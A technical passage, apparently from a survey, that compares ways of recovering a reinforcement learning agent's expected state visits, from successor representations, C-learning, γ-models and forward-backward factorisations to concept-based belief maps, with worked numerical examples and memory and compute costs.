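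At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 visits per row leads to an error of at most 0.04 in the recovered transition probabilities. An error of 0.1 visits per row, which is 1% of the row's total, can lead to an error of up to 0.5. A matrix may therefore show where the agent goes without being accurate enough to recover the dynamics.

Many papers use a smaller matrix that records visits between states and omits actions. Inverting it gives the transition probabilities averaged over the policy's choices. If the agent in the three-state chain always goes, this matrix contains no information about what waiting would do. It still reflects the layout of the places the agent visits. In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations*, Rangarajan and Rao (2026) clustered the states of a 9 × 9 grid using its successor matrix, and the five clusters matched the grid's five rooms.

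### Learning visits for a frozen policy

The update for M requires a transition (s, a, s′) and a next action. If the agent's policy is frozen and we can query it, we can draw the next action from it, even if a different agent collected the transitions. We therefore need to record during training only if we want the visits implied by the agent's own updates.

In the earlier example of a Q-table after one update, the belief map shows half a visit to the goal, whereas M would converge to the true value of 10 visits.

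The accuracy of M depends on how representative the recorded transitions are. If we learn M from the earlier ten recorded attempts from S, which succeeded unusually often, it overstates the visits to the goal, just as the Q-values did. More records would reduce this error.

Missing transitions are worse. Suppose the data for the original chain contain no step from the hallway to the goal, and M starts at zero. The hallway's row stays at zero, so the row for (S, go) ends up with only one visit, to its own pair. You could detect the problem by summing that row, which gives 1 instead of 10.

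A neural network's estimates in such gaps can be too high. Azad and colleagues encountered this when they learned visitation from expert demonstrations and used it as a reward. They added noise to the demonstrated states and actions and trained the network to give lower outputs the further the noisy copies were from the originals. This keeps an agent close to the demonstrations, but it would bias estimates of how often an agent visits unfamiliar states. Their method also takes the next action from the stored demonstration, so it learns the demonstrator's visits. To estimate another agent's visits from the same data, we would have to replace that action with one from that agent's policy.

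Approximation also weakens the guarantees. Blier and colleagues cite a convergence result for estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features. The result assumes that the transitions come from the policy's own long-run behaviour, so it doesn't cover old data from another policy.

If a simulator is available, we can run the frozen policy and count its discounted visits directly. A run of T steps misses a share γᵀ of them, so at γ = 0.99 each run must last about 460 steps to capture 99%. Counting gives the visits from one starting state-action pair, whereas learning M gives them from every pair that the data cover.

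### Successor features

With millions of states, a row of M is too long to store. Successor features, which Wiltzer and colleagues trace to work by Barreto and colleagues in 2017, replace it with a shorter list. A designer or a neural network gives each state-action pair x a list φ(x) of d numbers, its features. The learner then estimates the expected discounted sum ψ(x) of the features that the agent will encounter:

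ψ(x) ← ψ(x) + α [ φ(x) + γ ψ(x′) − ψ(x) ]

In matrix form, ψ = MΦ, where Φ has one row of features for each state-action pair. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r = Φw, then Q = Mr = ψw. Successor features are therefore enough to compute the Q-function for any such reward.

Successor features are usually not enough to recover the expected visits. The row of visits from x is a solution m of mΦ = ψ(x). This equation has only one solution if the rows of Φ are linearly independent (rank |S||A|). That requires at least as many features as state-action pairs, so ψ(x) would be no shorter than the row of M.

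Suppose an agent can get from S to the goal through either of two corridors, and a designer gives both corridors the same features:

| State | Features |
|---|---|
| S | (1, 0, 0) |
| Left corridor | (0, 1, 0) |
| Right corridor | (0, 1, 0) |
| Goal | (0, 0, 1) |

At γ = 0.9, the successor features of S are (1, 0.9, 8.1) whichever corridor the agent uses. They give the total discounted visits to the corridors, 0.9, but not which corridor the agent visits.

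Different visit counts can give the same sum of features even when every state has different features. If A, B and C have the features (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), then 9 visits to A give a sum of (9, 9), and so do 4.5 visits each to B and C. Without further information about the agent, we can recover the visits to a single pair y from this sum only if some weighted sum of the features equals 1 at y and 0 everywhere else. In the corridor example, the third feature does this for the goal.

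When a network also learns the features, it can make them useless, because setting all features and successor features to zero satisfies the update perfectly. Blier and colleagues note about one such method that the network needs an additional task, such as reconstructing the state from its features. Perfect reconstruction would guarantee that different states have different features but, as A, B and C show, not that we can separate their visits. Azad and colleagues use only the norm of the successor features, as their reward. This single number doesn't indicate which features the agent will encounter.

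### Successor measures in continuous spaces

Continuous states create a different problem, because the expected number of visits to a single state can be zero. Suppose an agent jumps to a uniformly random point between 0 and 1 at every step. It has zero chance of ever landing on exactly 0.5, or on any other given point, so every point except the starting one has zero expected visits. But at γ = 0.9, the agent makes 9 discounted visits after the start, and on average a tenth of them, 0.9, fall between 0.5 and 0.6.

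The successor measure therefore assigns expected visits to regions. Blier and colleagues prove that it exists for any fixed policy, that its total is still 1/(1 − γ), and that applying it to a reward function still gives the value function. They store it as a density m(s, g) relative to the distribution of states in the data, where s is the starting state and g a possible future state. If m(s, g) is 3 throughout a region that contains 10% of the data, the agent is expected to make 0.3 visits there. The initial visit to s is a spike that no smooth function can represent, so they add it separately.

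We can estimate the visits to a region from a sample of the data by adding up m(s, g) for the sampled states g inside the region and dividing by the size of the whole sample. As a check, the average of m(s, g) over all the data should be γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9.

One way to learn m is to choose a random goal g, reward the agent when it is at g, and apply temporal-difference learning, but the rewards become rarer and larger as the number of states grows. For m to be a density, the reward must be 1 divided by the goal's share of the data. With N equally common states, a random goal matches the current state with probability 1/N, and the reward is then N. The reward therefore has mean 1 and variance N − 1. In a continuous space, a random goal never matches the current state, so the agent gets no reward.

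Blier and colleagues avoid this by calculating the contribution of the reward exactly. After any transition from s to s′, the learner knows which goal the agent has just reached, namely s′. It therefore changes the parameters of m in the direction

γ ∇m(s, s′) + ∇m(s, g) [ γ m(s′, g) − m(s, g) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters and g is an independent random state from the data. The part with s′ raises the density at the state the agent has just reached. The part with g makes the density at s consistent with the density at s′. The average update is the same as with random goals, but its variance is finite if m is smooth and bounded, and every transition provides information.

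The future state g can also be a list of features, such as a robot's position without its velocity. The density then gives the visits to each combination of feature values, while successor features give only a sum. With the features (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2), the density would separate the visits to A, B and C, but not the visits to the two corridors, which have the same features.

The forward-backward factorisation instead approximates the density by a product of features of the starting state and features of the future state.

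### Reading visits from a classifier

A goal-conditioned agent's Q-values don't together form a successor measure, because the Q-values for each goal describe a different policy. Blier and colleagues consider an environment where the agent can choose any state as its next state. With 10 states, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 per step at the goal, a state's value is 10 when it is itself the goal and 9 for each of the other nine goals. These values sum to 91, but the discounted visits of any single policy sum to 10.

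Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, begin with a fixed policy and turn the estimation of visits into a classification problem. They train a classifier to tell whether a state g comes from the agent's future after (s, a) or is a random draw from a reference distribution p(g), usually the states in the data. With equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier outputs

C(s, a, g) = p₊(g | s, a) / [ p₊(g | s, a) + p(g) ]

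where p₊ is the probability density of the agent's discounted future states. Rearranging gives

p₊(g | s, a) = p(g) · C / (1 − C)

p₊ totals 1 and counts from the next state onwards. (The printed definition totals γ, but the recursive equation used in the algorithm gives a total of 1.) Multiplying p₊ by γ/(1 − γ) and adding the starting visit gives expected visits. For example, suppose the classifier outputs 0.8 throughout a region that contains 5% of the reference states. The ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so 20% of p₊ falls in this region, which at γ = 0.9 means 1.8 expected visits after the start. If the reference states are the data, C/(1 − C) times γ/(1 − γ) is the density m of Blier and colleagues.

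If the data come from the policy itself, the learner can sample a future state simply by drawing a number of steps k with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹ and taking the state k steps later in the same run.

For data from another policy, Eysenbach and colleagues use single transitions from (s, a) to s′ and let the policy under study choose the next action a′. The next state s′ is a positive example with weight 1 − γ. A random state g is a negative example with weight 1 and also a positive example with weight γw, where w is the current ratio C/(1 − C) for (s′, a′, g). This stands in for a sample from the later future, because w is how much more common g is in that future than in the reference distribution. At the optimum, the ratio satisfies a Bellman equation:

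w(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) P(g | s, a) / p(g) + γ E[ w(s′, a′, g) ]

where E is the average over the next state and action. With a table, the method converges to the correct density, so it can recover the visits of a frozen policy.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared C-learning with Q-learning that uses hindsight relabelling, where the new goals included both reached states and random states. They used a 5 × 5 grid, whose cells the agent observes as noisy, continuous positions, so that they could calculate the true density of future states. They measured error by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Q-learning's error was more than three times as large as C-learning's when the data came from the policy being evaluated, but C-learning's error was only 14% lower than Q-learning's when the data came from another policy.

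The researchers scaled each prediction to add up to 1 before measuring these errors. In a separate test without scaling, C-learning's predictions added up to 1, while Q-learning's consistently added up to less.

In one example from Eysenbach and colleagues, state 1 leads to itself or to state 2 with equal probability, and state 2 leads only to itself. At γ = 0.9, the future after state 1 is 9.1% in state 1 and 90.9% in state 2. Suppose the learner uses a random goal 95% of the time and the next state as the goal otherwise, which is the ratio they predict to be best for Q-learning. Solving their equations (after correcting a sign) gives Q-values of about 0.087 for state 1 and 0.470 for state 2. These sum to only 0.56, and rescaling them to sum to 1 still gives the wrong probabilities, 15.7% and 84.3%.

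In tests on simulated walking robots, C-learning's predictions of future states stayed accurate as γ increased, whereas a model that predicts one step at a time became inaccurate over long horizons. The tests measured the error in the average future state, so they did not show whether the predicted visits were spread correctly around that average.

Limiting w can distort the recovered visits. In most of the goal-reaching tasks, the researchers limited w to at most 2, and the exact limit had little effect on performance. But if the reference distribution gives each state in the three-state chain a probability of 1/3, the correct ratio at the goal state is 3, since all of the future is there. With w limited to 2, the Bellman equation gives 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1, so only 70% of the future appears to be at the goal.

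The full C-learning algorithm also trains a goal-conditioned policy, and it evaluates the classifier only at the goal g that the agent is pursuing. This gives the density at g, but not at the other states the agent visits on the way. To estimate the density at those states, we can fix one goal, freeze the policy conditioned on that goal, and train a classifier on all possible future states.

### Contrastive critics

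C-learning is one of a family of contrastive methods, which learn by comparing real examples with random ones. Instead of classifying one state at a time, a contrastive critic can score several candidates and pick out the true future state. Let f(s, a, g) be the score, and let the probability of choosing g be proportional to exp f(s, a, g). If the other candidates are random draws from p(g), the best possible critic satisfies

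exp f(s, a, g) = K(s, a) · p₊(g | s, a) / p(g)

K is a factor that doesn't depend on g. Training does not determine K, because multiplying the exponentials of all the candidates' scores by the same number does not change any choice.

We can find K afterwards because the average of p₊/p over the reference states is 1, so K is the average of exp f over those states. If exp f is 8 in the region with 5% of the reference states, and its average over all of them is 2, then p₊/p there is 8/2 = 4 and the region again receives 20% of the future. Without K, we could still rank states by how over-represented they are in the agent's future, but we couldn't calculate how many visits they receive.

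In another arrangement, the critic is given one future state g and trained to identify the state-action pair that led to it. The unknown factor then depends on g instead. The scores rank actions correctly for each g, but we can't compare scores across different values of g until we have found the factor for each. If p(g) is the overall distribution of future states in the training data, we can find the factor for a given g by averaging exp f over the state-action pairs in the data.

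### Models that generate future states

We can evaluate a density at a particular state, or use a generative model to sample states an agent will visit. A γ-model, which Wiltzer and colleagues attribute to Janner and colleagues (2020), uses a network to turn random noise into a state drawn from the agent's discounted visits, without simulating the steps in between.

The training target follows from the Bellman equation. After a transition from s to s′, the target is s with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise a sample from the model's current prediction for s′. Training brings the distribution of the model's samples for s closer to this mixture.

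We estimate the visits to a region by dividing the share of samples that fall in it by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9 and 1,000 samples, the estimate for a region with 0.9 true visits has a standard error of about 0.09. For a region with only 0.01 visits, we expect one sample in 1,000, so rare but important states are easy to miss.

Long horizons are difficult because most of the target is the model's own output, 95% of it at γ = 0.95. Wiltzer and colleagues reduced this share to 77% by using five observed steps before sampling from the model, and found no clear benefit from using more. For a frozen policy, the five steps have to come from that policy, so this method can't be applied directly to old data from other agents.

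### Order and combinations of visits

Even exact expected visits leave out a lot. Suppose an agent starts in x and always goes to A, then to B, and finally to G, where it stays. In B, it has a 1/9 chance at each step of remaining there for another step. At γ = 0.9, it makes 0.9 visits to A and 0.81/(1 − 0.1) = 0.9 to B. Now swap A and B, so that the agent passes through B first and may linger in A. The expected visits from x are the same in both environments:

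| Order | x | A | B | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7.2 |

Expected visits also don't show which visits occur together. Suppose the agent goes from x to A or B with equal probability and stays there forever. The expected number of visits to each is 4.5, and it stays the same if the agent instead chooses again between A and B at every step. But in the first environment, half of all runs never reach B, while in the second, almost every run visits both. With a reward of 1 in A and −1 in B, the average return from x is zero in both cases, but the standard deviation is 9 in the first and about 2.1 in the second.

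These ambiguities concern a single row of M, whereas the full matrix determines P_π and therefore the probability of every possible run. In the example with A, B and G, the row for A includes visits to B in one environment but not in the other. An explanation that shows only the row for the agent's current choice omits this information.

The distributional successor measure of Wiltzer and colleagues adds the combinations. For a single run, the discounted visits form a list that depends on what happened in the run. Expected visits are the average of these lists, whereas the distributional successor measure gives the probability of each list. For the agent that settles in A or B, it has two lists with equal probability, one with 9 visits to A and the other with 9 to B. The lists satisfy a Bellman equation with no average in it:

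visits from s = one visit to s + γ × (visits from s′)

where s′ is a random next state and the two sides have the same distribution. If the reward is a fixed function of the state, multiplying each list by the rewards gives the full distribution of returns.

This still does not always reveal the order. Wiltzer and colleagues compare the runs x₀, x₁, x₂, x₂, x₃, … and x₀, x₂, x₁, x₁, x₃, …, both of which stay in x₃ from then on. At γ ≈ 0.618, γ = γ² + γ³, so both runs have 0.618 discounted visits to each of x₁ and x₂, and their lists are identical. The same example shows why the reward must not be random. If each visit to x₁ earns an independent random reward with variance 1, the variance of the return is 0.38 in the first run and 0.20 in the second.

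Wiltzer and colleagues learn the distribution with a δ-model, a set of equally weighted generative models that each represent a different way a run might go. The loss compares the whole set with its Bellman target, so the models learn to cover different futures. In a grid where wind pushes the agent into a corner, different models learned to predict different corners. γ-models trained independently all learned roughly the same average.

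They used 51 models for a simulated pendulum and tested predictions of the return distribution for four rewards not used in training. The δ-model was more accurate than both the independent γ-models and simulated runs from a learned one-step model, whose errors accumulated. It also outperformed a baseline that used the true average return but did not model how returns vary. These tests measure the combinations of visits only indirectly, because different sets of lists can produce the same distribution of returns for a given reward.

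### What each quantity recovers

Every entry in the table except the belief map assumes that the learner has converged and that the transitions cover everything the policy would do. The belief map also describes a learner that has not converged.

| Quantity | What the learner estimates | Visits to each state? | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief map (H) | The visits that the agent's own updates added up | Yes, as implied by its Q-values | The real visits, if the updates were biased or incomplete |
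| Successor representation (M) | Expected visits under a fixed policy | Yes | From one row, the order and combinations of visits; from the full matrix, nothing about how the agent moves between pairs |
| Successor features | Expected discounted sums of features | Only with linearly independent features | How visits divide among pairs whose features are linearly dependent |
| Successor measure | A density relative to the data | Yes, for regions | Order and combinations, from one starting state |
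| Goal-conditioned Q-function | The value of pursuing each goal | No | What the agent passes on the way to a goal |
| C-learning classifier, fixed policy | Whether a state comes from the future or from random draws | Yes, after conversion to a density | Order and combinations, from one starting pair |
| Contrastive critic, fixed policy | Which of several candidates is the true future state | Yes, after finding the missing factor | Order and combinations, from one starting pair |
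| γ-model | Samples of future states | Yes, by counting samples | Visits to rare states, unless there are many samples |
| Distributional successor measure | The probability of each list of visits | Yes, including combinations | Sometimes the order, from one starting state |

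## What the extra learning costs in memory and computation

An agent that only has to act needs just one Q-value for each state-action pair. A belief map adds a row of expected visits for each pair. This takes little extra memory and computation in small environments, but the full map is impractical in large ones. We can then compute a row only when someone asks for it, or store a compressed map that loses some information about the visits.

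### The size of the tables

A problem with |S| states and |A| actions has n = |S||A| state-action pairs. A Q-table has n entries, and a full belief map has n². If the map counts visits to each state regardless of the action taken there, each of its n rows has |S| entries, for a total of |S|²|A|. The memory figures below assume four bytes per entry.

| Environment | Q-table | Full map | Map by state only | Memory for the three |
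|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (162 states, 2 actions) | 324 | 104,976 | 52,488 | 1.3 kB, 420 kB, 210 kB |
| Taxi (500 states, 6 actions) | 3,000 | 9 million | 1.5 million | 12 kB, 36 MB, 6 MB |
| 250,000 states, 4 actions | 1 million | 1 trillion | 250 billion | 4 MB, 4 TB, 1 TB |

The successor representation M is the same size as the full map. Double Q-learning needs two maps, which would take 72 MB for taxi.

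A laptop can easily hold the maps for cartpole and taxi. But the size of a map grows with the square of the number of states, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. Splitting each cartpole range in two would multiply the number of states by 16 and the size of the map by 256, to about 27 million entries.

The map also makes each update slower. A Q-learning update compares the |A| values of the next state and changes one entry. The matching update to H reads one row of n entries and rewrites another. A processor that can rewrite a billion entries per second needs 3 microseconds for a row of the taxi map, but a millisecond for a row with a million entries. At a millisecond each, a hundred million updates take about 28 hours, even if the whole 4 TB map fits in fast memory.

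A program can save space by storing only the non-zero entries. In taxi, the destination never changes during an episode, so at least three quarters of the full map is always zero. A finished greedy policy needs far fewer non-zero entries than the remaining quarter, since a 14-step route passes through at most 14 state-action pairs. However, the map also contains non-zero entries from routes the agent preferred earlier in training. With α = 0.4, each update of a row multiplies these old entries by 0.6, so they take 28 updates to shrink to less than a millionth of their original size. Dropping tiny entries saves memory but makes the map only approximately consistent with the Q-values.

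### The size of the networks

Yau and colleagues list the layers of the networks they used in place of tables. Counting one weight per connection and one bias per unit gives these sizes:

| Network | Units per layer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, Q-values | 4, 128, 512, 2 | 67,714 |
| Cartpole, belief map | 162, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 648 | 4,035,720 |
| Taxi, Q-values | 4, 500, 2,000, 6 | 1,016,506 |
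| Taxi, belief map | 500 (state) and 6 (action), 1,024 and 128, 2,048, 500 | 3,899,764 |

In cartpole, the belief network is about 60 times as large as the Q-network. It is 38 times as large as the table it replaces, although it distinguishes only the same 162 groups of states. Such a network can, however, generalise from one group to another.

In taxi, the belief network is only about four times as large as the Q-network, partly because the Q-network is oversized, with a million parameters for a function with 3,000 values. The belief network is also smaller than it would be with the cartpole design, which takes a state and outputs the rows for all actions at once. In taxi, that design would need 6 × 3,000 = 18,000 outputs, and the last layer alone would have 37 million parameters. Yau and colleagues instead made the action a second input, so the network outputs one row at a time. They also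 combined the visits for all actions in each state, which leaves 500 outputs and about a million parameters in the last layer.

The action input was introduced to speed up training, but the paper doesn't report how much time it saved. A saving is plausible because each observed transition provides a target for only one action. A network that outputs the rows for all six actions computes five rows that have no target at that step.

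In fully connected networks like these, the arithmetic per training example is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Learning the map therefore takes about 60 times as much arithmetic per example as learning the Q-values in cartpole, and about 4 times as much in taxi. Training also needs more memory than the finished network, because the Adam optimiser stores two running averages for each parameter and the learner stores an older copy of the network to compute its targets. This raises the memory for the cartpole belief network from 16 MB to about 64 MB.

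### Computing a row on request

Explaining a single choice requires only one row of H. If the training log records the next action m used in each update, we can compute that row by reading the log backwards, without building the map.

The calculation keeps two numbers for each pair, a weight w and a visit count v. All of them start at zero, except that the pair whose row we want has a weight of 1. For each update at (s, a), starting with the last one in the log, let u be the current weight of (s, a). Then

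v(s, a) ← v(s, a) + αu

w(s, a) ← (1 − α)u

w(s′, m) ← w(s′, m) + αγu

and the third line drops out if s′ ends the episode. The weight of a pair is the share of its row, as it stood at that point in training, that went into the final row. Each forward update built a new row from 1 − α of the old row, α of a visit to the pair itself and αγ of the next pair's row, and the three lines undo this. At the start of the log all rows were zero, so v is then exactly the row of H.

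For the four updates worked out earlier in the three-state chain, reading backwards gives (S, go) 0.5 visits to itself, 0.225 to the hallway and 0.101 to the goal, the same values as the map.

Each logged update takes a few operations, regardless of n. With a million pairs, the weights and counts take 8 MB. A log of a billion updates takes another 8 GB if it stores the pairs (s, a) and (s′, m) as four-byte numbers, while the map takes 4 TB. In taxi, the map takes only 36 MB. A log exceeds that after 4.5 million updates, so the map uses less memory in long training runs.

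The observer can use a simulator to find the true visits under a frozen policy. In taxi, where the moves and the greedy policy are deterministic, one run of at most 200 steps is enough. Randomness increases the number of runs needed. The earlier agent that settles in A or B makes either 9 or 0 discounted visits to A at γ = 0.9, so estimating the average with a standard error of 0.1 takes 2,025 runs. Each run needs 44 steps to capture 99% of the discounted visits, for a total of about 89,000 steps.

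With known dynamics, we can instead solve for the row. The row m of M for a starting pair x satisfies

m = 1₍x₎ + γ m P_π

For taxi, this is a system of 3,000 equations, and solving it by elimination takes about 18 billion operations, or a few seconds on a laptop. For a million pairs, elimination would take nearly 10¹⁸ operations. Applying the equation repeatedly, starting from zero, takes far fewer when each action has few possible next states. With at most five next states and a deterministic policy, each round takes at most 5 million multiplications. At γ = 0.99, 459 rounds account for 99% of the visits, so computing the whole row takes about 2.3 billion multiplications and uses well under 100 MB.

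Computing rows on request therefore takes far fewer resources than storing them all, provided that the observer has the log, a simulator or the dynamics. If the observer has none of these, or gets too many requests to compute each row separately, it needs a compressed map.

### The forward-backward factorisation

A large matrix takes up less space if we can write it as the product of two thin ones. The forward-backward factorisation, which Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, credit to Touati and Ollivier (2021), does this for expected visits. Every pair has two lists of d numbers, F for its role as a starting pair and B for its role as a visited pair, and

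M(x, y) ≈ ρ(y) F(x) · B(y)

where ρ(y) is the share of the training data at y. (Zheng and colleagues multiply M by 1 − γ, which these formulas omit.) The lists contain 2dn numbers. With d = 50, that is 300,000 for taxi instead of 9 million, and 100 million for a million pairs instead of a trillion, which reduces 4 TB to 400 MB. Looking up one entry of M takes about 50 multiplications.

The full method covers a whole family of policies. F takes a further input z, a list of d numbers that selects a policy π_z, while B stays the same for all policies. In state s, π_z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. For a new reward r, the user computes

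z_r = Σ_y ρ(y) r(y) B(y)

and selects the policy with z = z_r. If the factorisation is exact, the Q-values of this policy are

Q(x) = Σ_y M(x, y) r(y) = F(x, z_r) · z_r

The policy therefore takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a policy that is greedy for its own Q-function is optimal. An exact factorisation would give the optimal policy for any reward, along with its Q-values and expected visits, without further learning.

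Neural networks learn F and B from recorded transitions. For a transition from x to s′, with x′ the next pair under π_z and y an independent random pair from the data, training minimises the average of

½ [ F(x, z) · B(y) − γ F⁻(x′, z) · B⁻(y) ]² − F(x, z) · B(x)

where F⁻ and B⁻ are older copies of the networks. Zheng and colleagues show that this amounts to a regression on M(x, y)/ρ(y), with a Bellman target in place of the unknown true value. Nothing in it forces the product to be positive or the visits in a row to add up to 1/(1 − γ), so an observer should check both.

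In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) trained such a model with d = 50 in 2.32 hours per simulated environment on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Four related methods took 2.50 to 3.17 hours. They then used the frozen model for four to six tasks per environment. Searching for a good z by trying out policies worked better than computing z_r from the formula, which they attribute to approximation errors in the model. They did not test the predicted visits directly.

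### What a small d loses

Zheng and colleagues conclude that an exact factorisation requires d ≥ n, because M is invertible and so has rank n, while the product of an n × d matrix and a d × n matrix has rank at most d. At d = n, F and B for a single policy contain 2n² numbers, twice as many as M, and in continuous spaces no finite d gives an exact factorisation.

They also prove that a smaller d can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the optimal Q-values. The formula for z_r turns n reward values into d numbers. If d < n, some non-zero reward r must give z_r = 0, so the predicted Q-values F(x, z_r) · z_r are zero everywhere. The true optimal Q-values can't all be zero, because the Bellman equation would then make r zero. Scaling up r increases the true values by the same factor but leaves the prediction at zero, so the error can be made as large as we like.

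The earlier example of two corridors from S to the goal shows the problem. Suppose B is the same for both corridors and both are equally common in the data. A reward of 1 in the left corridor and −1 in the right one gives z_r = 0, so the model's value for both routes is zero. At γ = 0.9, the true values are 0.9 for the left route and −0.9 for the right. The model's predicted visits are also wrong, because with the same B for both corridors they are always equal.

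The error in the theorem can be arbitrarily large only because the reward can be. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, every true Q-value is within 1/(1 − γ) of zero, so a prediction of zero is never off by more than that. The number of rewards affected is a more serious problem. In taxi with d = 50, the rewards that the model treats as zero form a subspace of at least 2,950 dimensions out of 3,000. How much this matters depends on whether people ask about such rewards. Rewards that differ sharply between neighbouring states, such as an indicator reward for a single state, are likely to be treated as zero.

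### Learning the visits of one policy

In forward-backward training, the policy π_z depends on F, and F has to predict the visits of π_z, so the target changes whenever F does. Zheng and colleagues prove that the usual argument for convergence, which relies on each update shrinking the distance between any two candidate solutions, doesn't apply here. This leaves open whether the method converges.

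The model was trained in an environment with three states and three actions, using exact visits in the loss. After 100,000 gradient steps, the error in M(x, y)/ρ(y) was still about 0.04. The model also failed a check that doesn't require knowing the true visits. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change which policies are optimal, so F should stay the same when z_r changes in this way.

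The alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, drops z from F and learns the visits of a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data, so the target no longer moves. In the same environment, all errors fell below about 10⁻⁷ within 40,000 steps. For a new reward, the method computes the Q-values of the data-collecting policy and chooses the action with the highest value. This improves on that policy but doesn't always produce an optimal one.

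The one-step method scored higher than the original on eight of ten groups of simulated control tasks, although several of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. The largest gain was for a four-legged robot, whose average score rose from 246 to 645. The average improvement is listed as 24% in the abstract but as a factor of 1.4 in the main text, which matches the mean of the ten ratios in the published scores.

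The simpler one-step model can't show where the improved policy will go, a drawback that these scores don't reflect. It estimates the visits of the policy that collected the data, whereas the original model estimates those of the policy it recommends. The one-step model suits an observer who has a frozen agent and data from that agent. The limit on d still applies, because M has rank n for every policy.

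### Leaving out the first steps

How well a small d works depends on the singular values of M, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. The largest error of the best rank-d approximation equals the first singular value it leaves out. Dubail, Stojanovic and Proutiere (2025), in *Shift Before You Learn*, prove that every singular value of M is at least 1/(1 + γ), measured relative to the agent's long-run distribution of visits. This is because I − γP_π stretches no vector by more than a factor of 1 + γ, so its inverse, M, can't shrink one by more than that factor. Any approximation with rank below n therefore has an error of more than 0.5 in some direction, and increasing d from 50 to 500 doesn't change this minimum.

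Much of this error comes from the first few steps. Consider an agent that jumps to a random pair at every step, with all n pairs equally likely. When γ = 0.9, this gives M = I + 9P_π. All rows of P_π are the same, so it has rank 1. The identity matrix has rank n, but it represents the starting visit, which the observer already knows.

Dubail and colleagues therefore approximate the shifted successor measure

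M_k = (P_π)ᵏ M

which contains the visits from step k onwards. In the random-jump example, M₁ = 10P_π, so skipping a single step reduces the rank from n to 1. In general, an agent's position after several steps depends less on exactly where it started. Dubail and colleagues analyse a random walk through four rooms with single connections between neighbouring rooms. If each room is well connected inside, the walk soon forgets its starting cell but not its starting room, and rank 4 is then nearly enough. The shift required grows only like log n, whereas the walk takes on the order of n log n steps to forget its starting room.

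Shifting doesn't help if the effect of the starting state on the agent's later position never fades. For example, if an agent always moves clockwise round a ring of n states, each starting state leads to a different state after any given number of steps, so M_k has the same singular values as M for every k.

Dubail and colleagues tested the method in a maze with 104 states and 4 actions, where the full matrix has 173,056 entries and a rank-40 approximation needs about a fifth as many numbers. They used the matrix to choose actions for reaching random goals. With the exact matrix, shifting made low-rank approximations more successful. When they learned the matrix from data, large shifts made the results worse, because states further ahead are harder to predict. A shift of three steps worked best at rank 40. These tests measured how often the agent reached its goal, which it can do even if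 the estimated visits along the way are wrong.

To recover all the visits, we have to put the first steps back:

M = I + γP_π + … + γᵏ⁻¹(P_π)ᵏ⁻¹ + γᵏM_k

Dubail and colleagues expect this kind of combination to help in tasks where local information matters. The early terms take little space when each action has few possible outcomes. On a grid, an agent can reach at most 13 cells within two moves. With 250,000 cells and four actions, storing the early terms takes 13 million numbers, and a rank-40 approximation of the rest takes 50 million. Together they take about 250 MB, compared with 1 TB for the full table. Whether rank 40 is accurate enough depends on how quickly the agent's location stops depending on where it started.

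### Repeating each action

Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction*, reduce the effective rank by changing how the agent acts. Their agent repeats each action several times before choosing again, and the model receives only the states at which the agent chooses. Repeating an action k times raises the eigenvalues of its transition matrix to the power k. With ten repeats, an eigenvalue of 0.99 becomes 0.90, but one of 0.8 becomes 0.11. Repetition therefore preserves slow changes, such as moving from room to room, and almost eliminates fast ones.

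In a continuous four-room maze, raising d from 25 to 400 did not improve results when the agent chose a new action at every step, and larger models had larger errors in the Bellman equation. Repeating actions helped, usually most with 5 to 10 repeats, but too many repeats removed details the task required. For a given time horizon, a lower discount factor with repeated actions worked better than a high discount factor alone.

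Azad and colleagues support this with a bound on the error in the optimal Q-values, which is at most

2√n · max|r| / (1 − γ)

times the error in M, measured by its largest singular value. The bound illustrates the trade-off but guarantees little. With 3,000 pairs and γ = 0.9, the factor is about 1,100 times the largest reward, while the Q-values themselves never exceed 10 times the largest reward. To be informative, the bound would need an error in M of roughly 0.01. If the agent's long-run visits are evenly spread, no approximation with rank below n gets under 0.5. Azad and colleagues say that they aimed for a simple bound, not the tightest one.

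Unlike shifting, repeating actions changes the agent. The expected visits describe an agent that repeats each action for several steps, so they don't explain an existing agent that chooses at every step. They also omit the states the agent passes through between choices. If an agent repeats each action ten times and crosses a doorway on the fourth, the model records no visit to the doorway.

### Counting visits to concepts

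A designer can choose what the compressed map keeps, rather than leaving this to an algorithm as in the methods so far. Yau and colleagues suggest learning the belief map over concepts that people understand, such as a pinned piece in chess. Let c(s, a) be a list of K numbers, each 1 if the corresponding concept applies and 0 otherwise. Replacing the indicator in the belief-map update with this list gives a map with nK entries, whose rows are successor features for the concepts the designer chose.

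With a million pairs and 20 concepts, the map takes 80 MB instead of 4 TB. In large environments a network has to produce the rows, but it needs only K outputs per action, one for each concept. If the cartpole Q-network's two outputs were replaced with ten concept counts for each action, the network would have about 77,000 parameters, compared with 4.0 million for the belief network. Only an experiment could show whether such a small network would be accurate enough.

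Some choices of concepts lose almost no information. The taxi maps that Yau and colleagues published show only the taxi's position and whether the passenger is on board, which makes 25 × 2 = 50 concepts. The starting state fixes the destination and where the passenger is waiting, so the counts for these 50 concepts determine the visits to all 500 states, as long as the agent never drops the passenger off in the wrong place. A map of these concepts has 150,000 entries, a sixtieth as many as the full map.

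The 50 position counts are not enough for consistency with the Q-values, because the taxi's reward also depends on its actions. Adding counts of ordinary steps, illegal attempts and deliveries restores consistency, because

Q = 20 × (deliveries) − 10 × (illegal attempts) − (ordinary steps)

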